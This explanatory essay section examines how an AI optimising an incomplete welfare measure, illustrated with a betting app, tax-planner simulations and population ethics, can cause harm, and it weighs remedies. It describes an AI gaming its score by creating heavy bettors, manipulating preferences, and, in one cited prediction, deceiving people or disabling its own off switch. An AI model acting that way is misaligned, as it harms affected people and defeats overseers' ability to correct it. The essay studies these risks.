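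OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. If a model chose which instructions to follow by its own view of society's good, OpenAI would be left deciding moral questions for everyone. The *Model Spec* (2025) did include preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's aims. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets, and models should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values.

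The two companies' approaches probably lead to similar behaviour when it comes to a bettor's own choices, since both start from what the user wants and allow for concern about the user's welfare. They differ more in their reasons for protecting others. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh harms to third parties as part of acting well, whereas OpenAI places more emphasis on instructions and on limits it has set in advance. Weighing can cover harms that no rule mentions, but it relies on values that training may have got wrong. Instructions and set limits are easier to inspect, but they protect the bettor's relatives only if whoever set the limits thought of harms like theirs.

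Both companies aim for what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment with the user or the business, with limits on harm to everyone else. Neither tells its models to maximise a measure of society's welfare, so the companies don't have to choose an aggregation rule for most conversations. But when a town asks a chatbot whether to license the betting app, the answer depends on how the chatbot weighs the 900 against the 60.

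## What happens when an AI optimises an incomplete measure

A town council that reads a flawed report on the betting app can add what the report left out, as the Australian officials did when they rejected a full advertising ban. An AI with the report's total as its objective does not correct for omissions. It searches for whatever raises the total, including changes that raise it only because the report left something out.

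### Turning light bettors into heavy ones

Suppose an AI chooses the app's promotions, and running costs stay at $140,000 however much people bet. Bettors' losses are a transfer, so each bettor adds to the starting count only what their betting appears to be worth to them. That is $11,000 for a heavy bettor and $150 for a light one. Turning a light bettor into a heavy one raises the score by

11,000 − 150 = $10,850.

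With informed value and two relatives counted, a heavy bettor adds 4,000 − 2 × 2,000 = $0, and the same conversion loses $150.

| How the objective counts a heavy bettor | A heavy bettor adds | Converting one light bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Face value, relatives left out | $11,000 | +$10,850 |
| Face value, relatives counted | $7,000 | +$6,850 |
| Informed value, relatives left out | $4,000 | +$3,850 |
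| Informed value, relatives counted | $0 | −$150 |

Correcting only one of the two omissions leaves the AI with a reason to create heavy bettors.

Before the AI optimises it, the score is $220,000 too high, at +$215,000 when the corrected total is −$5,000. If the AI then converts 20 light bettors, whose relatives are the 40 adults the app didn't affect before, the score rises to +$432,000 while the corrected total falls to −$8,000. The error doubles to $440,000, yet anyone watching the score would think the AI was doing well. The AI can do this without understanding addiction, by trying different promotions and keeping the ones that raise the score.

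### What optimisation does to whatever is left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem, which describes the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the AI an objective that rises with some attributes and omits at least one.

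They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. The score would rise, so the AI could not have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The numbers below show one possible path if no attribute can fall below zero.

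| Stage | Ad revenue | Quality of engagement | Diversity of content | Community well-being | AI's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises before it falls, so a trial that stopped midway would make the objective look sound.

How much people lose depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worlds in which pushing any attribute far enough leads to an impossible or undesirable outcome. In such a world, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, fully optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes people's utility below any given level.

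The model fits the betting app only loosely. In the model, the AI reduces an omitted attribute because doing so frees resources. In the app, harming the relatives frees nothing and is only a side effect of the spending that the score rewards. An AI could also stop well short of full optimisation, or an omitted attribute could improve along with the ones the AI is pursuing. The conversion calculation is therefore better evidence about the app than the theorem.

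Another objection is that a designer might include everything people care about, but in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit this point to a 2026 review by Neth and show that these simplified objectives can fail too. The reward model that scored an unclear answer above a clear one had this kind of fault because it included clarity but weighted it wrongly.

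In their simplest case, the AI's objective agrees with human values about every outcome except a few. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings:

| Setting | Value to people | Value in the AI's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

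The objective values three of the four settings correctly, but a strong optimiser would still crash the trains. If people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong value is enough to cause such a failure, and the number of settings to check grows exponentially with the number of switches. These results show that a disastrous objective could pass an accuracy test, but they don't show how often training would produce one.

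### Planners trained on a welfare score

Researchers have already trained AI systems on explicit measures of welfare, though only in simulations and games. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. An AI planner sets the income tax rates and shares the revenue equally. Both the agents and the planner use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and learn to favour those that score well. The agents maximise their own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with work. The planner maximises social welfare, measured in one of two ways:

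- the average of the agents' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that agent's income before tax; or
- equality of income multiplied by total production.

With four agents, the planner beat the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal tax rates by 8 per cent on the first measure and 12 per cent on the second. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. Which existing tax did better also depended on the measure. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez tax always beat a simplified US federal income tax on weighted utility, but the US tax often did better on equality times production.

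Neither measure is neutral. Zheng and colleagues call the first "utilitarian", but it gives low earners extra weight even after allowing for the falling value of extra money. The second includes how much agents earn and how evenly, but leaves out how hard they work, which lowers their utility.

The results also depend on what the agents can do. The agents learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, and the planner still outperformed the alternatives, but the agents couldn't hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about responses the simulation leaves out. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions aren't meant for real economies.

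Later versions use language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner outperformed three other tax systems, including the Saez tax, in the paper's own simulation. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave 100 simulated workers incomes and life stories based on US census data. Compared with actual US rates, their planner's taxes scored 93 per cent higher, and taxes found by searching around the planner's solution scored 114 per cent higher. The score is the sum of each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. If a worker's utility stays the same while their earnings halve, their contribution doubles, so a planner could raise the score by making people earn less. When three simulated workers voted on who would set taxes, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

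Another approach replaces the designer's welfare function with votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game for real money. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal number each, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as people did, then trained an AI to design the rule that would win the most votes.

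New players compared the AI's rule with several alternatives:

| Alternative to the AI's rule | Share who preferred the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Division by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the closest alternative disappeared when starting wealth was most unequal.

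Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In their game, the majority had a reason to limit its own share, because it needed the rich player's contributions. When wealth was unequal, a second AI, trained on simulated players who were perfectly rational, paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. The 900 light bettors on the betting app have no such reason for restraint, because they need nothing from the relatives.

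A follow-up shows what a money total can miss. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an AI shared out a common pool of resources, which lasted only if players returned enough to it. The AI maximised the players' total earnings, which were about 150 per cent higher than under the best rule the researchers had first designed by hand. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's. In a final comparison with a retrained AI, the simpler rule produced slightly less money but shared it more equally. Players clearly preferred it and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The AI's objective included neither fairness nor ease of understanding.

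### Changing people, or how many there are

All these planners worked with a fixed group of players, and their objectives took the players' preferences as given. A more capable AI could raise a welfare total by changing who is in the group or what they want.

Suppose advertising makes each of the 900 light bettors willing to pay $250 for the evenings they used to value at $150. The starting count rises by $90,000 although the app is the same. A hedonist would call this a gain if the advertising makes the evenings more fun, but nobody is better off if it only makes people keener to pay. An AI that maximised life-satisfaction scores could instead raise them by persuading the relatives to expect less from life.

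A designer could tell the AI to count only the preferences people had before it acted. That removes the reward for manipulating people's preferences, but it also gives the AI no credit for helping someone discover a love of music. Counting their later preferences rewards both. Distinguishing between them requires a view about which influences are legitimate, which a welfare total doesn't provide.

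An AI could also direct resources to whoever turns them into welfare most efficiently. Robert Nozick imagined such a recipient, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that people might be able to build something like it. A digital mind might run faster than a human brain, cost less to keep alive, feel more intense pleasure, and be easy to copy.

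If a dollar produces 1,000 times as much welfare for a digital mind as for a resident, maximising the plain sum of welfare gives the digital mind all of the treasury's $75,000. The Nash product is less vulnerable to this because differences in scale don't affect which allocation maximises it, so if utility is proportional to money, everyone gets the same share. But this protects residents only while the number of digital minds is fixed. With 999,000 copies of the digital mind and 1,000 residents, equal shares leave the residents with 0.1 per cent of the money between them.

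Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise between humans and digital minds might reduce total welfare only slightly. If digital minds make the economy vastly richer, giving them 99.99 per cent of resources would produce nearly as much welfare as giving them everything, and the remaining 0.01 per cent might still make humans very well off. This helps humans only if the AI's objective includes the compromise, since an AI that strictly maximised total welfare would give digital minds the last 0.01 per cent too.

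Total and average welfare can rank outcomes differently when an AI's choices affect how many people exist. For a fixed population, they always give the same ranking, because the average is the total divided by a constant. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it can't be used to choose between them.

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 people at 50 and 1,000 at 40 | 90,000 | 45 |
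| 60,000 people at 1 | 60,000 | 1 |

Maximising the total favours 60,000 lives barely worth living over 1,000 very good ones. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion". Maximising the average avoids this result, but it counts adding the extra 1,000 people at 40 as a change for the worse, although their lives are good and nobody else loses. Maximising the average can also reward getting rid of people who are badly off. An AI that maximised the average welfare of the town's residents could raise its score by getting the 40 relatives to move away, even if moving did nothing for them.

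If the measure counts only the people who will exist whatever the AI does, the AI gets no reward for creating people. It also gets no penalty for creating people whose lives are miserable. A designer could add a separate rule against that, but would then need to explain why a new person's suffering counts and their happiness doesn't.

### What the remedies cost

Eckersley's proposal that an AI should remain uncertain about its objective seems a natural response to an incomplete measure. The result depends on how the AI handles the uncertainty. Suppose it gives a 50 per cent probability to the starting count and 50 per cent to the corrected one, and maximises the expected score. Converting a light bettor is then worth

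0.5 × 10,850 − 0.5 × 150 = +$5,350.

The AI still creates heavy bettors. It would stop only if the probability that the starting count is right fell below about 1.4 per cent, because much more is at stake under that count. Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask which count is right, but asking would add only $75 to the expected score, by avoiding a 50 per cent chance of losing $150. If a delay cost more than $75, the AI wouldn't ask.

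A more cautious AI would act only when the action is an improvement under every plausible welfare function. It would refuse the conversion, which raises welfare on one count and lowers it on the other, but could still cut the app's running costs, which raises both. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering and has the same gaps. The two counts give opposite answers on whether to license the app at all, so the AI must leave that decision to somebody else. The result also depends on which functions are included. If they all omit the bettors' children, an action can be an improvement under every function and still harm those children.

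A designer can use hard limits to forbid particular harms without having a good measure of them. For instance, a $5,000 cap on annual losses could stop the AI from turning anyone into a bettor who loses $10,000 a year. But if spending implies value at the same rate as before, a bettor who loses $4,999 still adds about $5,500 to the starting count, so the AI can gain about $5,350 by moving a light bettor to just below the cap.

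Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader limit that requires the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In their model, any gain in the score is then a real gain. But the designer has to know what to hold constant, and a designer who could list everything omitted could have put it in the objective. They also consider letting people revise the objective as the AI works. This can guarantee improvement for a while if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and pursues the attributes that currently matter most. For the app, somebody would have to notice the new heavy bettors and change the objective before the AI created many more.

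Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard the AI optimises. One such design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible promotions create heavy bettors, and these have the highest scores. A maximiser always chooses one of the 10. A quantiliser that picks from the top 100 does so 10 per cent of the time, but it often misses the best of the harmless promotions. It also protects less well over repeated choices. If the AI chooses again every week, the chance of at least one harmful promotion in a year is over 99 per cent.

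The most ambitious alternative replaces welfare with power, meaning people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that considers many goals each person could have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one, without trying to learn what anyone wants. Because these estimates are probabilities between 0 and 1, nobody can become a utility monster by wanting things more intensely.

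If a person can bring about any one of X outcomes with certainty, their measured power is log₂ X, so two options count as one unit. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham prefer, the AI ranks situations at a given moment by the sum of −1/X over everyone, which strongly favours people with few options. Cutting one person from two options to one lowers the sum by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who already has two options can offset that.

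They tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door blocked one simulated human's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, without information about where the human wanted to go. Their analysis also suggests that such an AI would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and would give people the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they probably wouldn't. That could rule out offering the app to someone who seemed likely to lose control.

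They also predict less welcome behaviour. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more of their goals, or disable its own off switch if it considered itself very helpful. The measure doesn't directly count pleasure or suffering, so a relative's distress matters only as far as it limits what the relative can do.

It also does not prevent many small gains from outweighing a few severe losses. Suppose everyone in the town starts with 100 certain options. The app gives each light bettor one more, while debt leaves each of the 20 heavy bettors and 40 relatives with 50. The 900 light bettors' gains add up to about 0.09 and the losses to 0.6, so the AI would reject the app. It would accept the app if there were more than 6,060 light bettors.
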